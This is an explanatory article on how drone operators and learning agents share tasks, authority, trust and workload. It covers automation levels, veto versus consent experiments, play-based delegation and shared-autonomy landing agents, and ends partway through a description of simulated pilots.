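# Human-machine teaming between drone operators and learning agents: sharing tasks, trust and cognitive load

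## Operators, drones and learning agents

Human-machine teaming is the joint work of people and software agents on a shared task. With drones (unmanned aerial vehicles, or UAVs), human operators fly, supervise or command one or more aircraft, and software agents do part of the work. Some of these are learning agents, whose behaviour comes from training on data, trial and error or human input, and not only from hand-written rules. A trained agent can now out-fly a champion pilot, but trained agents still sometimes inspect the wrong object. An operator would often catch that mistake but cannot run a whole fleet alone. Researchers study how operator and agent divide the tasks, how the operator teaches the agent, how much one person can keep track of, and how far the operator should trust the agent's reports.

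### The jobs in a drone mission

A drone mission consists of roughly five jobs. Flying means keeping the aircraft stable and on course from one fraction of a second to the next. Navigating means choosing the destination and route. Someone also has to watch the sensors, mostly cameras, decide what the images mean and how to respond, and communicate with the other people involved.

Trained agents have advanced furthest at flying. In April 2025 a team from Delft University of Technology raced a drone in Abu Dhabi on an indoor track with eleven gates and no external positioning system. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drone, using one camera and an inertial sensor, reached speeds of up to 100 km/h and beat three world-champion pilots in a knockout tournament. Crowded races are harder because drones collide. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent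 Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026), agents raced against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. In five one-on-one races the agent always finished, while Schaepper covered 53 percent of the distance on average before a collision ended the run. Schaepper had finished all ten trials alone on the same track, and the researchers attributed the difference to the risks that a trailing pilot takes. Their drones got their positions from motion-capture cameras around the track, so the races tested control and provide little evidence about vision.

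Navigation has moved from hand-drawn waypoints towards plain language. In *VLN-Pilot* (2026), a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, acts as the pilot indoors, where there is no satellite positioning, and follows free-form instructions. According to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a language model that writes unrestricted program code for each instruction is slow, and the TypeFly system cuts the delay to under half a second by restricting the model to a tiny drone-specific language. That is fast enough to replan a route but far too slow to fly the drone directly, since the Delft network sends the motors a new command every two thousandths of a second. *UAV-Flow++* (November 2026) still described following high-level instructions as a fundamental challenge.

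Agents now help with the camera work too. In 2025 ComEd, an electricity utility in Illinois, began a pilot programme that uses drones and AI to search for damaged power poles (CBS News, *ComEd's pilot program uses drones, AI to search for damaged power poles*, 2026). Confirming the right object is harder than reaching the right place. *RACO* (2026), a training method for inspection drones, addresses cases where the drone reaches the correct neighbourhood but stops at a useless viewing point or confirms a similar object nearby. Ordinary success rates tend not to reveal this fault.

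People still make most of the decisions. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concludes that general-purpose AI does not yet match human drone operators. Small models answer quickly but cannot handle many complex decisions. Large models can weigh context, but they are too slow for many drone tasks and have not been shown to work reliably when conditions vary. This conclusion concerns military drones, so it may be too pessimistic for civil work such as power-line inspection, where conditions are easier.

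### Policies, rewards and three senses of learning

A learning agent chooses its actions using a policy π, a learned rule that at each moment takes an observation o, such as the drone's position, speed and tilt, and returns an action u = π(o), such as a motor setting. In most current systems, π is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights.

Reinforcement learning sets those weights by trial and error. The designers write a reward r, a score for each moment of flight, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to maximize the total over the flight, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N. In *Learning on the Fly*, Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025) penalize a hovering drone for distance from the target point, for movement, and for commands that depart from what hovering requires. A policy loses points at every step while it drifts or jerks back toward the target.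 Training mostly takes place in simulation, where crashes do no damage. Because the simulator is never exact, engineers vary the simulated drone's properties at random, often by 40 percent or more in the Delft work, so that the real drone's properties fall within the range.

The rule a learning agent acquires in training isn't written down anywhere, so an operator can't look up why the drone banked left. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, give an example from a video game in which a person and a trained agent each steer a spaceship. Some agents learned to spin as they flew, possibly because of a quirk in how the game registered collisions. Their human partners could still play with them, but the spinning made no sense to them.

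"Learning" has three senses in this field, and they matter differently to an operator. Most often it means that engineers train the agent's policy once, freeze its weights and put it on the drone, as with the racing agents. A frozen policy can still adapt. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained 1,000 separate policies, each for a different simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), and then trained one small network to imitate them all. That network flew ten real quadrotors, from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, and adjusted to an unfamiliar one within milliseconds. Its weights stayed fixed, and it adjusted through a short-term memory that carries information from one moment of flight to the next.

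An agent can also learn between missions by retraining on what the operator did. When the operator demonstrates a manoeuvre or overrides the agent's error, that example becomes training data for the next version. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026), a review, includes a study of one person with five drones that also involves demonstration and correction.

Adaptation in flight goes further, because the weights change while the drone is in the air. In the system that Pan and colleagues built, software compares the real flight with the simulator's prediction, corrects the simulator, retrains the policy inside it and loads the new weights, all within about five seconds of training. Under a large disturbance, the average hovering error was 0.105 metres, against 0.231 metres for a policy with weights fixed before take-off. Without any disturbance, the fixed policy did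 about as well (0.013 against 0.015 metres), so relearning helps only when something has changed. Relearning can also make an operator's experience with the agent out of date, which does not happen when the weights are frozen.

When experiments with operators use trained agents, the agents have usually stopped learning, so every participant works with the same one. For instance, participants in the 2025 experiment *Trust in machines* worked with a simulated surveillance drone whose route planner had been trained with reinforcement learning. Other experiments use scripted automation or a hidden person who plays the AI (a Wizard of Oz study). Nobody appears to have counted how many studies use each design. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies published between 2007 and 2024 and judged adaptability "often underexamined", which fits the preference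 for fixed agents but doesn't measure how common they are. Most of what researchers know about trust and workload therefore describes how people get used to a partner that doesn't change.

### The operator's side

An operator *in the loop* has to make or approve a decision before the drone acts on it. An operator *on the loop* watches while the agent acts and can step in. Supervisory control is a wider term for arrangements in which the operator sets the goals and intervenes when necessary, while the machine flies the drone from moment to moment.

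Workload is how much of the operator's limited mental and physical capacity the task takes up. Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Low workload does not guarantee good situation awareness, because an operator with almost nothing to do may have lost track of where the drone is.

Trust is the operator's attitude that the agent will help reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the operator stands to lose something. Reliance is what the operator does with the agent's output. Experimenters often infer trust from reliance, but this inference is less reliable than it seems. In the 2024 study *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, 32 volunteers guided several simulated aircraft at once while an AI system proposed routes, which they could accept, reject or ignore. The researchers took these choices as a sign of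 trust, but a volunteer may accept a route because there is no time to check it. Questionnaires, the other common measure, also have problems.

### Teammate or tool

Whether such an agent is a teammate or a tool is an old dispute, and partly one about words. Lyons and colleagues compare an autopilot with an autonomous drone that takes the place of a trusted wingman. A pilot sets the autopilot much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift, since it is predictable and easy to verify. The same pilot would recoil from flying a dangerous mission with the drone, which requires believing that it will help when needed. On this view, a machine becomes a candidate for teammate when it and the pilot depend on each other to do the work and it has initiative, meaning the ability and authority to act without an order. Lyons and colleagues add communication, recognisable intent and a shared picture of the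 task.

Engineers who build agents as team players tend to ask for three more practical properties. The agent should be observable, so the operator can see its status and intentions; predictable enough to plan around; and directable, so the operator can change what it is doing.

Computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, the best-known opponent of the teammate idea, prefers the word "supertool". McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, sums up the rule for using one as "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution". For a drone, that means checking the planned route, starting the flight and supervising it. Shneiderman argues that calling a machine a teammate encourages designers to imitate people when they should exploit what computers do differently, and that it blurs who is responsible. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the debate, also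 links talk of teammates to ambiguous responsibility. Advait Sarkar, another critic whom McCarthy cites, points out that people don't describe a carpenter as collaborating with a hammer.

Defenders of the teammate view reply that a machine can be a teammate without being like a human one. Search-and-rescue dogs work in teams with people, and nobody expects conversation from them. Defenders also find the tool camp's favourite examples, such as digital cameras and satellite navigation, too simple to prove much about agents that act on their own. Some researchers set a very high bar for teammates. In 2007 Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass required them to share mental models and put the group's needs before their own, and concluded that robots could not qualify. Others reject the choice between tool and teammate, and *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) argues that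 an AI system can be an assistive tool and a teammate at once.

Both camps want an agent that is predictable and directable. They disagree about interdependence and initiative, and about whether giving a machine initiative weakens the operator's responsibility. Learning agents do not fit easily into either camp's view. A racing policy acts too fast for an operator to approve each manoeuvre, which rules out Shneiderman's approach at that level, but it does not choose its own goals or explain its actions. Lyons and colleagues concede that the most capable trained agents may also be the hardest to understand and work with.

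Hughes and Habli sorted 54 studies from 53 papers on human-AI teams and found no clear line between tool and teammate. In the largest group, 18 studies, the AI gives advice and a person decides. Defining a team as one where people see the AI as a teammate and the AI has abilities of its own would exclude 25 of the 54 studies (46 percent). The review *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, from May 2026, reports that people at work tend to view AI as a subordinate. For drones, the label probably matters less than how the operator and the agent depend on each other. An agent that marks cracks for the operator to confirm and an agent that steers while the operator aims the camera both count as "teaming", but a finding about one may well not hold for the other.

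### An inspection flight

In an online experiment reported in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), 116 people used a simulated drone to look for potholes. The drone could inspect automatically, but its reliability could change with the weather.

On a clear morning, the agent flies along the road and marks potholes, and the operator checks each mark before passing it to the repair crew. The first marks are all correct, so the operator begins to check only every third one, then hardly any, and uses the free time to write up yesterday's flight. As the operator's trust has grown, the agent has taken over judging what counts as a pothole, though nobody decided that it should.

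Then it starts to rain. The agent keeps marking but makes more errors, and the screen looks much the same. Unless the operator notices, the repair crew gets a bad list. An operator who notices would sensibly take the controls and fly closer, since poor light or distance can make manual flying necessary, as *A Collaborative Approach for Surface Inspection Using Aerial Robots and Computer Vision* noted in 2018. This increases workload. The 2022 paper *Teammates Instead of Tools* cites research in which workload rose as an agent became less reliable, because operators took over more manual control, and other research in which operators neglected to monitor agents when workload peaked. So while the operator is steering, the agent's remaining marks get even less scrutiny. A second drone in the air would make this worse, because too much information for one operator leads to poor inspections, as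 *A Robotic Cognitive Architecture for Slope and Dam Inspections* describes.

Newer agents would not remove the problem. *RACO* dates from 2026, and when the drone confirms the wrong object next to the right one, its report looks normal.

After half an hour the rain stops and the automatic inspection is reliable again. The operator, who has just found four false pothole detections in a row, keeps flying by hand, and the last stretch of road takes twice as long as the first.

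## Dividing tasks and authority between operator and agent

On the pothole flight, part of the operator's job passed to the agent by default. Engineers try to decide who does what before take-off by choosing a level of automation for each task, which is how much of the task the machine does and who has the final say. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control remote vehicles under water, set out the best-known scale of levels, which drone researchers still use.

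### Levels and stages

The scale has ten steps. Suppose a drone inspecting a power line passes an insulator that may be cracked, and the choice is whether to fly back for a second look.

| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help. The operator decides and flies the drone back. |
| 2 | Lists all the options, such as a second pass, a hover with the zoom lens, or carrying on. |
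| 3 | Cuts the list to a few. |
| 4 | Suggests one option. |
| 5 | Suggests one and carries it out if the operator approves. |
| 6 | Suggests one and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it within a set time. |
| 7 | Flies back on its own, then always informs the operator. |
| 8 | Flies back and informs the operator only on request. |
| 9 | Flies back and informs the operator only if the software rates the event as worth reporting. |
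| 10 | Decides and acts alone. |

The step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the operator does nothing. At level 5 the drone waits for approval, which wastes battery if the operator is busy with another aircraft. At level 6 it acts unless vetoed, so a busy operator can let a bad decision through by missing it. Which is safer depends on the task. A veto suits flying home on a low battery, because waiting is the dangerous choice there, while approval suits descending close to a live wire.

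The same drone may hold its altitude at level 10 and leave the diagnosis of the insulator to the operator at level 1, so one number can't describe the whole aircraft. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages and lets the designer choose a level for each. On the inspection drone, gathering information means keeping the insulator in frame and in focus. Analysing it means turning the pictures into a judgement, such as a 70 percent chance of a crack. Deciding means choosing between a second pass and moving on, and acting means flying the second pass.

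Parasuraman and colleagues choose the levels by looking first at how each would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, skills, and complacency, which is the habit of not checking. Then they consider how reliable the automation is and how serious a mistake would be. They advise automating the gathering and analysis of information heavily, but being more careful with decisions and actions when the stakes are high. A badly framed picture can be retaken, but a bad decision may send a climber up the wrong pylon. They also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An operator who no longer flies the drone has to watch it, which many people find harder to do well. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, later applied the same model to operators who supervise several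 uncrewed vehicles and only occasionally take manual control.

Some learning agents fit the four stages better than others. An inspection agent that outputs a label and a probability keeps analysis separate from decision. A racing policy maps observations directly to motor commands with no separate decision stage, so the operator has to exercise authority at a higher level, by choosing the course or ordering a landing.

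### Approval or veto

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022) compared four levels directly. Forty-one people each supervised four simulated drones that flew themselves over a desert landscape and photographed the soldiers they detected. Each soldier then had to be labelled friendly, enemy or neutral. Missions lasted five minutes, and at the end the participant picked the safest route for a supply convoy. Everyone worked at all four levels, in varying order. The software was right about 92 percent of the time. In each mission it missed two of 26 targets and, where it did the labelling, mislabelled two of the 24 it found. Participants knew in advance to expect roughly one error in ten.

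In the manual condition (level 1) the participant labelled every picture unaided. Under "advice" (level 4) a message suggested a label, which the participant still had to enter. Under "consent" (level 5) the label was already in place, and the participant confirmed or changed it. Under "veto" the agents filed the labels themselves and the participant could go back and change them. On Sheridan's scale this last condition is really level 7, because the label took effect before anyone could stop it.

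| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with six scales) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Participants who chose an unsafe route, of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Effectiveness rating, 1 to 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Participants were more accurate and had less distress and workload with consent and veto than with manual and advice. Consent and veto did not differ from each other, and neither did manual and advice. Advice was almost no help, even though the agents were doing an extra job. Participants said they still had to open each picture, judge it and enter an answer, so the suggestion saved them almost no work. Some also started to doubt themselves when a suggestion was wrong.

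Veto seems as good as consent except in how well participants caught the agents' mistakes. The share of wrong labels they left uncorrected rose with the level of automation and was highest under veto, where they also found the fewest of the targets that the agents had missed. Participants believed the opposite, and many said that veto gave them more time to catch errors. The route choices fit the same pattern, but seven bad routes in 164 missions are too few to support a conclusion. Agents working alone would have labelled 22 of the 26 targets correctly, or 84.6 percent. If the accuracy scores count the same 26, people working by hand did no better than the agents would have done alone, and the gain under consent came from combining the two.

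Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the levels. However, the researchers had removed six participants whose trust scores or manual picture-taking (their measure of distrust) were far from the average, making a difference in trust harder to detect.

### Which cases should reach the operator

Under consent the operator reviews every case, and under veto perhaps very few. The same researchers suggested testing an intermediate approach where agents show their confidence in each label so that the operator knows which ones to review. A simple rule makes this idea exact, though the rule and its numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

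Let *p*ₒ be the chance that the operator judges a case correctly and *p*ₐ the chance that the agent does. Let *V* be the value of being right, and *c* the cost of the operator's attention. The agent should refer the case when

(*p*ₒ − *p*ₐ) × *V* > *c*

The left side is the expected gain from letting the operator decide. If *V* = 100, *c* = 8 and the operator is right 95 percent of the time, an agent that is right 90 percent of the time should decide alone, because a referral would gain only 0.05 × 100 = 5 and cost 8. At 70 percent the gain is 25, so the agent should refer. The agent should refer whenever its probability of being right is below *p*ₒ − *c*/*V*, here 0.87.

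If the operator is handling too many drones and their accuracy has slipped to 75 percent, referring the second case would gain only 5, so it stays with the agent, even though the agent is wrong three times in ten. Both options are poor, and a sensible designer would add others, such as hovering for a closer picture or holding the case until the operator has time. If a missed crack could bring down the line, *V* might be 1,000. Referral would then gain 50, so even the overloaded operator should see the case.

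The agent has only an estimate of its accuracy, though, and the estimate can be wrong. An agent that estimates 0.90 when the truth is 0.70 keeps a case it should have referred and forgoes a net gain of 25 − 8 = 17. An agent that estimates 0.70 when the truth is 0.90 makes a needless referral, for a net loss of 8 − 5 = 3. With these numbers, the loss from overconfidence is nearly six times as large. Overconfidence is also harder to detect, because the operator will complain about needless referrals, while a wrongly kept case makes no work for anyone until the repair crew arrives. On the pothole flight, an agent whose confidence stayed high when it rained would have referred no extra cases.

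The value of a referral system also depends on whether the agent can pick out its own doubtful cases, because confidence that is right on average isn't enough. If the agents put 92 percent on every one of the 24 labels, their confidence would match their accuracy, but the rule would send none of the labels to the operator (the gain is 3, the cost 8) and both errors would get through. If they were instead certain and correct about 20 labels and gave the other four a 50 percent chance, the average would be the same, but the operator would see exactly those four, at a net gain of 37 each.

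The rule also assumes that the operator judges each case independently of the agent. An operator who sees the agent's answer filled in may accept it, and then the real *p*ₒ on referred cases is closer to *p*ₐ than the designer thinks.

### Delegating by named plays

Referral deals with single judgements, but operators also need a quick way to hand over whole jobs. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) describes one borrowed from team sports, where a coach calls a play by name and players who know it work out their own movements within it. For drones, a play sets out the steps towards a goal and who is responsible for each. When the operator calls "return to base", the software plans the route, the descent and the landing.

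Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, argued that delegation only works if operator and software share a model of the task as a hierarchy, with jobs divided into smaller jobs, so that the operator can hand over work at any level. One operator might just command "inspect the line", while another, worried about the sun, might add that the drone should stay on the north side and take the third pylon first. The division of labour then depends on how much the operator specifies each time, so the designer doesn't have to set one division for everyone. They also described a prototype for planning drone missions.

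In 2024, a NASA team tested a software assistant that recommends plays to drone pilots. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified pilots each supervise four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. The pilots could always call three plays: Return to Base, Emergency Land, and Reconfigure Asset, which gives one drone's remaining route to another. In half of the 15-minute trials they also had the assistant, which showed a mission risk score from 0 to 100 and recommended a play once the score reached 50. Pilots could type "why" to get the reasons. In some trials a single drone's battery drained abnormally fast, and in the others a weather change cut visibility for all four drones.

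Performance, workload, situation awareness and trust did not differ significantly between assisted and unassisted trials. Average workload was 20.9 with the assistant and 22.4 without, and trust was 4.55 against 4.33 on a five-point scale. Workload was so low throughout that the assistant had little to reduce.

With the assistant, all ten pilots acted on both the failing battery and the weather. Without it, five acted on the weather and two on the battery, which most of the others never noticed. If the assistant made no difference, there would be a 1 in 128 chance that all eight pilots whose response to the battery differed between the two conditions would differ in the same direction. Pilots also responded faster with the assistant (34 seconds against 67 in the weather trials), although the 67-second figure covers only the five who responded. Nine of the ten strongly agreed that the assistant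 was useful for this kind of mission. Pilots rated the assisted control station higher for the awareness they needed in unplanned events (4.7 against 4.0 out of 5), the only rating that differed significantly.

The researchers scripted the assistant's recommendations, so they were always sound. Nine pilots followed them in both trials, while the tenth acted before the recommendation arrived, and half launched a play without previewing it. This is efficient when the advice is good, but the experiment did not test how the same pilots would respond to a learning agent that gave bad advice, such as landing a healthy drone.

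A November 2026 study tested named commands on a harder kind of target, a swarm that nobody can command directly. Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, put 24 people in virtual reality and asked them to herd 25 simulated animals into a pen, using a robot helper in place of a sheepdog. With a joystick, the participant steered the helper directly. With commands, the participant pressed a button for Flank Left, Flank Right, Drive or Stop, and the helper worked out the movement. For Drive, it kept heading for the point

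*P* = *C* − (*R* + *d*) *û*

where *C* is the centre of the flock, *R* the distance from the centre to its farthest edge, *d* a safety gap and *û* the direction from the flock to the pen. The helper therefore stayed behind the flock and never ran into the middle of it, even as the flock moved and changed shape.

Participants penned about 20 animals in 90 seconds with the commands and about 10 with the joystick. They rated their workload at 9.66 on a 21-point scale with the commands and 11.87 with the joystick. A loosely bound flock was harder to herd with either method, and the commands did not help significantly more with such a flock, contrary to what the researchers expected. One participant liked the commands because they were "easier on the shepherd and harder on the sheepdog". Even so, 10 of the 24 participants preferred the joystick, and 14 wanted a mixture in which they could override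 the helper by hand. The next section covers this kind of shared control.

Part of the gain came from knowledge the researchers had built into the commands. They had hand-coded where to stand behind a flock, which is most of what a shepherd has to learn, while joystick users had one 90-second practice run to work it out. A learned policy could replace the hand-written rules for each command. The operator would still know what "drive" is for, but could no longer look up where the helper would go.

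### When the agent can refuse

In all these experiments the operator could overrule the software. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, in *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency in Crewed Autonomous Intelligence Surveillance*, also tested an arrangement where the operator could not. Thirty people looked for ships from a mock-up of a small crewed aircraft while an AI pilot flew it over the sea, and 27 provided complete data. Twenty-two had no flying experience. Each person faced eight scenarios, which combined four ways of dividing authority with two levels of difficulty (10 slow ships or 20 faster ones).

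In the basic mode, the AI pilot flew a search pattern, and the operator could redirect it at any time by clicking on the map. In the mode the researchers called collaborative, a click was only a request. The AI pilot complied when it could and otherwise showed an alert and carried on. In a third mode, the operator's clicks always took effect, but the AI pilot avoided a keep-out circle around each ship. In the fourth, it suggested better search patterns, which the operator could accept, reject or ask it to rework.

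The keep-out mode gives the software final authority only over keeping the aircraft outside a circle around a ship. For an aircraft at position *x* and a ship at *z* with a circle of radius *D*, the software computes *h* = ‖*x* − *z*‖² − *D*², which is positive outside the circle and zero on its edge. At every moment it picks the steering command closest to the one the operator's waypoint calls for, provided that *h* never falls faster than a limit that shrinks to zero at the edge. The aircraft can therefore approach the circle, ever more slowly, but can't enter it. Elsewhere, the software leaves the operator's command nearly unchanged.

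The collaborative mode clearly caused the most frustration. Mental demand, time pressure and effort did not differ significantly between modes, so refusal annoyed people without making the job measurably harder. In interviews, participants mostly attributed their frustration to the AI pilot never explaining why it had refused. Several pilots in the NASA simulation similarly wanted the assistant to show its reasons without being asked. Yet participants rated their own performance highest in the collaborative mode, so it is hard to call that mode a clear failure. People spoke warmly of the keep-out mode, and some said it made them trust the AI pilot more.

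Situation awareness fell as the task got harder, from 79 percent of questions answered correctly to 61 percent. Under the heavier load, it was best in the mode where operators had to evaluate the AI pilot's suggestions, which is consistent with the 2022 experiment, where operators caught errors better under consent. This evidence is weak because the researchers asked only one question after each scenario, which left 27 answers for each combination of mode and load. The participants were also imagining themselves on board, and an operator on the ground may react more calmly to a refusal.

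### Tasks that depend on each other

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue in *Coactive Design* that the important tasks are joint ones, whereas levels, stages and plays all assume that a designer can divide a mission into pieces and assign them. When the agent flies and the operator diagnoses the insulator, whether the operator can see a crack depends on where the agent puts the camera, and the best place for the camera depends on what kind of crack the operator suspects. A chart that assigns flying to the agent and diagnosis to the operator leaves out this exchange, which makes up much of the work.

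Johnson and colleagues distinguish required dependencies from opportunistic ones. The operator can't inspect the insulator unless the drone goes there, so that dependency is required. Opportunistic dependencies involve help that the other party could manage without, such as the agent warning that the sun will soon be behind the pylon, or the operator mentioning that this insulator model usually cracks at the base. Allocation charts tend to miss this help because no task strictly needs it.

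Giving a task to an agent also creates new dependencies. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to find the way has to tell the dog where to go. Likewise, once an agent flies the drone, the operator needs a display of where it will fly next. Reassigning one task can also affect performance on another. In the 2022 experiment, the researchers changed only who labelled the targets, but participants also got better or worse at spotting targets that the agents had missed.

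Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that levels of automation help much in predicting how people perform. Responding to a critique by the researcher David Kaber, they agree that the models' predictions often fail to match what operators do in complex systems. They want researchers to move from artificial laboratory tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face.

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replies that the scheme holds up as a model of a trade-off. More automation reduces workload and improves results while the automation performs well, but it leaves the operator less prepared for its failure. The 2022 results fit this, since workload and the number of corrected errors were both lowest under veto. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, answers the complaint about rigidity by setting the level separately for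 each function, such as object recognition or guidance, and allowing it to change during the mission (discussed in a later section).

The objection is right about design but does less damage to the scale itself. Interdependence analysis helps a designer find out what operator and agent need from each other, but someone still has to settle who has the last word when they disagree, and the levels are a clear way to record that decision. Johnson and colleagues tried their method in a simulated contest for disaster-response robots, so its advantage for drones remains to be shown. The analysis is needed, though, because a designer can put the second pass at level 5 and still get a poor inspection if the approval request appears after the drone has flown on. The operator then has to decide from a picture taken on the wrong side of the insulator.

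## Sharing the controls of one drone

In shared autonomy, a pilot (the usual term in this research for an operator at the sticks) and a learning agent control the same drone at the same time, and software combines their commands into one. This goes a step further than the mixture of commands and manual override that many participants in the herding experiment wanted.

Landing shows why a pilot and a learning agent need each other. A pilot standing ten metres away can easily see how high the drone is and how far to the left or right, but has to judge its distance from how big it looks. An agent with cameras under the drone can locate the platform precisely, but doesn't know whether the pilot wants that platform or the one beside it. Operators often choose or change the target during the flight, so the agent has to work out the goal from the pilot's poor steering.

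### Choosing the nearest good action

In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) trained an agent to help without knowing the goal. At each moment the agent takes in the aircraft's state and the keys the pilot is pressing. For every available action *a*, a neural network estimates *Q*(*a*), the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. Software subtracts the lowest of these estimates from all of them, which gives shifted values *Q*′(*a*), and keeps only the actions for which

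*Q*′(*a*) ≥ (1 − α) × *Q*′(best action)

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the tolerance for poor piloting. From the remaining actions, the software carries out the one most similar to the pilot's input.

Suppose a lander is sinking fast and drifting to the right, and has four possible actions. The network estimates a value of −5 for steering left with the main engine on, −8 for the engine alone, −13 for steering left alone and −15 for doing nothing. Subtracting the lowest value, −15, from each gives 10, 7, 2 and 0. With a tolerance of 0.4, the cut-off is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so only the first two actions are allowed. If the pilot fires the engine alone, the lander does that, although steering left as well would be better. If the pilot only steers left, the lander steers left and fires the engine, because that action matches the pilot's steering, while firing the engine alone matches neither the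 pilot's steering nor the pilot's engine setting.

The same tolerance can let mediocre actions through when another available action is much worse, so it isn't a fixed safety margin. If the lander had a fifth action that would almost certainly crash it, valued at −115, the shifted values of the other four would be 110, 107, 102 and 100. The cut-off would be 66, and all four would pass, including doing nothing.

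The network learns its estimates through reinforcement learning. Part of the reward is the same for every pilot, such as a penalty for speed and tilt. The rest depends on the pilot's goal, with a large bonus for landing at the intended site. The agent can't see the site, so it can earn the bonus reliably only by treating the pilot's key presses as clues. Always taking the highest-valued action would make those clues less reliable, because people steer by watching what their inputs do and steer worse when the aircraft ignores them.

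### From a video game to a real drone

Reddy and colleagues first used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player brings a spacecraft down between two flags. The agent alone rarely crashed but landed at the right site in only 2.6 percent of games. A simulated pilot with slow reactions landed correctly in 15 percent and crashed in 75 percent. Together they landed correctly in 28.7 percent and crashed in 18.6 percent.

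Twelve people then played 30 games alone and 30 with the agent, at a tolerance of 0.6. Each landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the agent. The pairs also beat the agent flying alone, although they crashed more than it did. The researchers had strengthened the lander's legs because the standard game was too hard for people. Participants found the agent somewhat inconsistent and thought it slowed the descent too much.

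The drone experiment was much smaller, with four people each flying a real quadrotor 20 times alone and 20 times with the agent. They saw only what the drone's camera showed and had 30 seconds to land on a pad with the camera facing one of four objects, such as a red chair. The agent's input included the pad's location but not which object the pilot had to face. Pilots rarely reached the pad alone but did so consistently with the agent.

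In this experiment the tolerance was 0 when the pilot pressed no key and 1 otherwise. At 1 the cut-off is zero, so every action is allowed and the drone follows the pilot's input. At 0 only the best action is allowed. Either the pilot or the agent was therefore flying at any given moment. Participants turned the drone towards the object, then let go of the keys while the agent flew to the pad. The experiment shows that dividing the work helped four people, but it did not test intermediate tolerances on a real drone.

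Switching control between the pilot and the agent may be good enough for some tasks. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared switching with continuous sharing for steering a simulated telepresence robot, which carries a camera around a building for a remote user, and found similar outcomes. Switching also lets the pilot know who is flying.

### Learning from simulated pilots

Kal Backman, Dana Kulić and Hoam Chung of Monash University studied a harder case, in which there are several possible landing places and the agent has to find them itself. They used a simulated drone in a web browser in *Learning to Assist Drone Landings* (2020) and a real drone in *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022).

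The real drone carries two downward-facing cameras that record colour and depth. A neural network compresses their images into a short list of numbers. During training, a second network has to use that list to rebuild a depth map and a map of the places where all four legs could stand. The list therefore has to keep the shape of the ground but can drop details such as texture. The researchers trained the networks on 80,000 simulated examples with random materials and lighting, and added artificial camera noise. Compression makes it easier for the agent to learn. In the browser version, a simulated pilot missed the platform's centre by an average of 0.67 metres when flying alone, 0.37 metres with an agent trained on raw images, and 0.25 metres with one trained on compressed images.

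The policy learns with TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that can output any velocity. Reddy's agent picks from a short list of actions, which is too coarse for a gentle landing. One network, the actor, proposes a velocity from the compressed images, the drone's motion, the pilot's stick command and a memory of the preceding moments. Two others, the critics, estimate how much reward the proposal will bring, and training uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating it. The critics receive the pilot's intended platform as input, which is possible because only the actor flies the real drone. The actor has to infer the platform. When the researchers hid the goal from the critics too, the final rate of correct, safe landings in training was 55 percent, a level the other versions reached in the first 22 percent of training.

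The drone flies at the average of the two commands. If the pilot thinks the drone is already over the platform and commands only a descent at 0.4 metres per second, while the agent commands 0.6 forward and no descent, the drone moves forward at 0.3 and down at 0.2. This arrangement fits none of Sheridan's levels, because neither the pilot nor the agent has the final say. The reward penalizes distance from the intended platform, unsafe landing positions, speed near the ground, and any difference between the agent's command and the pilot's.

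The actor never outputs an explicit guess about which platform the pilot wants, but it contributes little until the pilot's goal is clearer. In flights with people, its corrections were small when the drone was more than 1.5 metres from the target, where a push on the stick could mean any of several platforms. They grew as the drone came closer and shrank again in the last 0.3 metres.

Two million training steps would exhaust any group of volunteers, so simulated pilots took their place. Each one flies towards its own estimate of where the platform is, and updates the estimate at every step. Leaving out the scaling constants, the rule is

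new estimate = old estimate + *c* × (agent's command − pilot's command) + *s* × (true position − old estimate)

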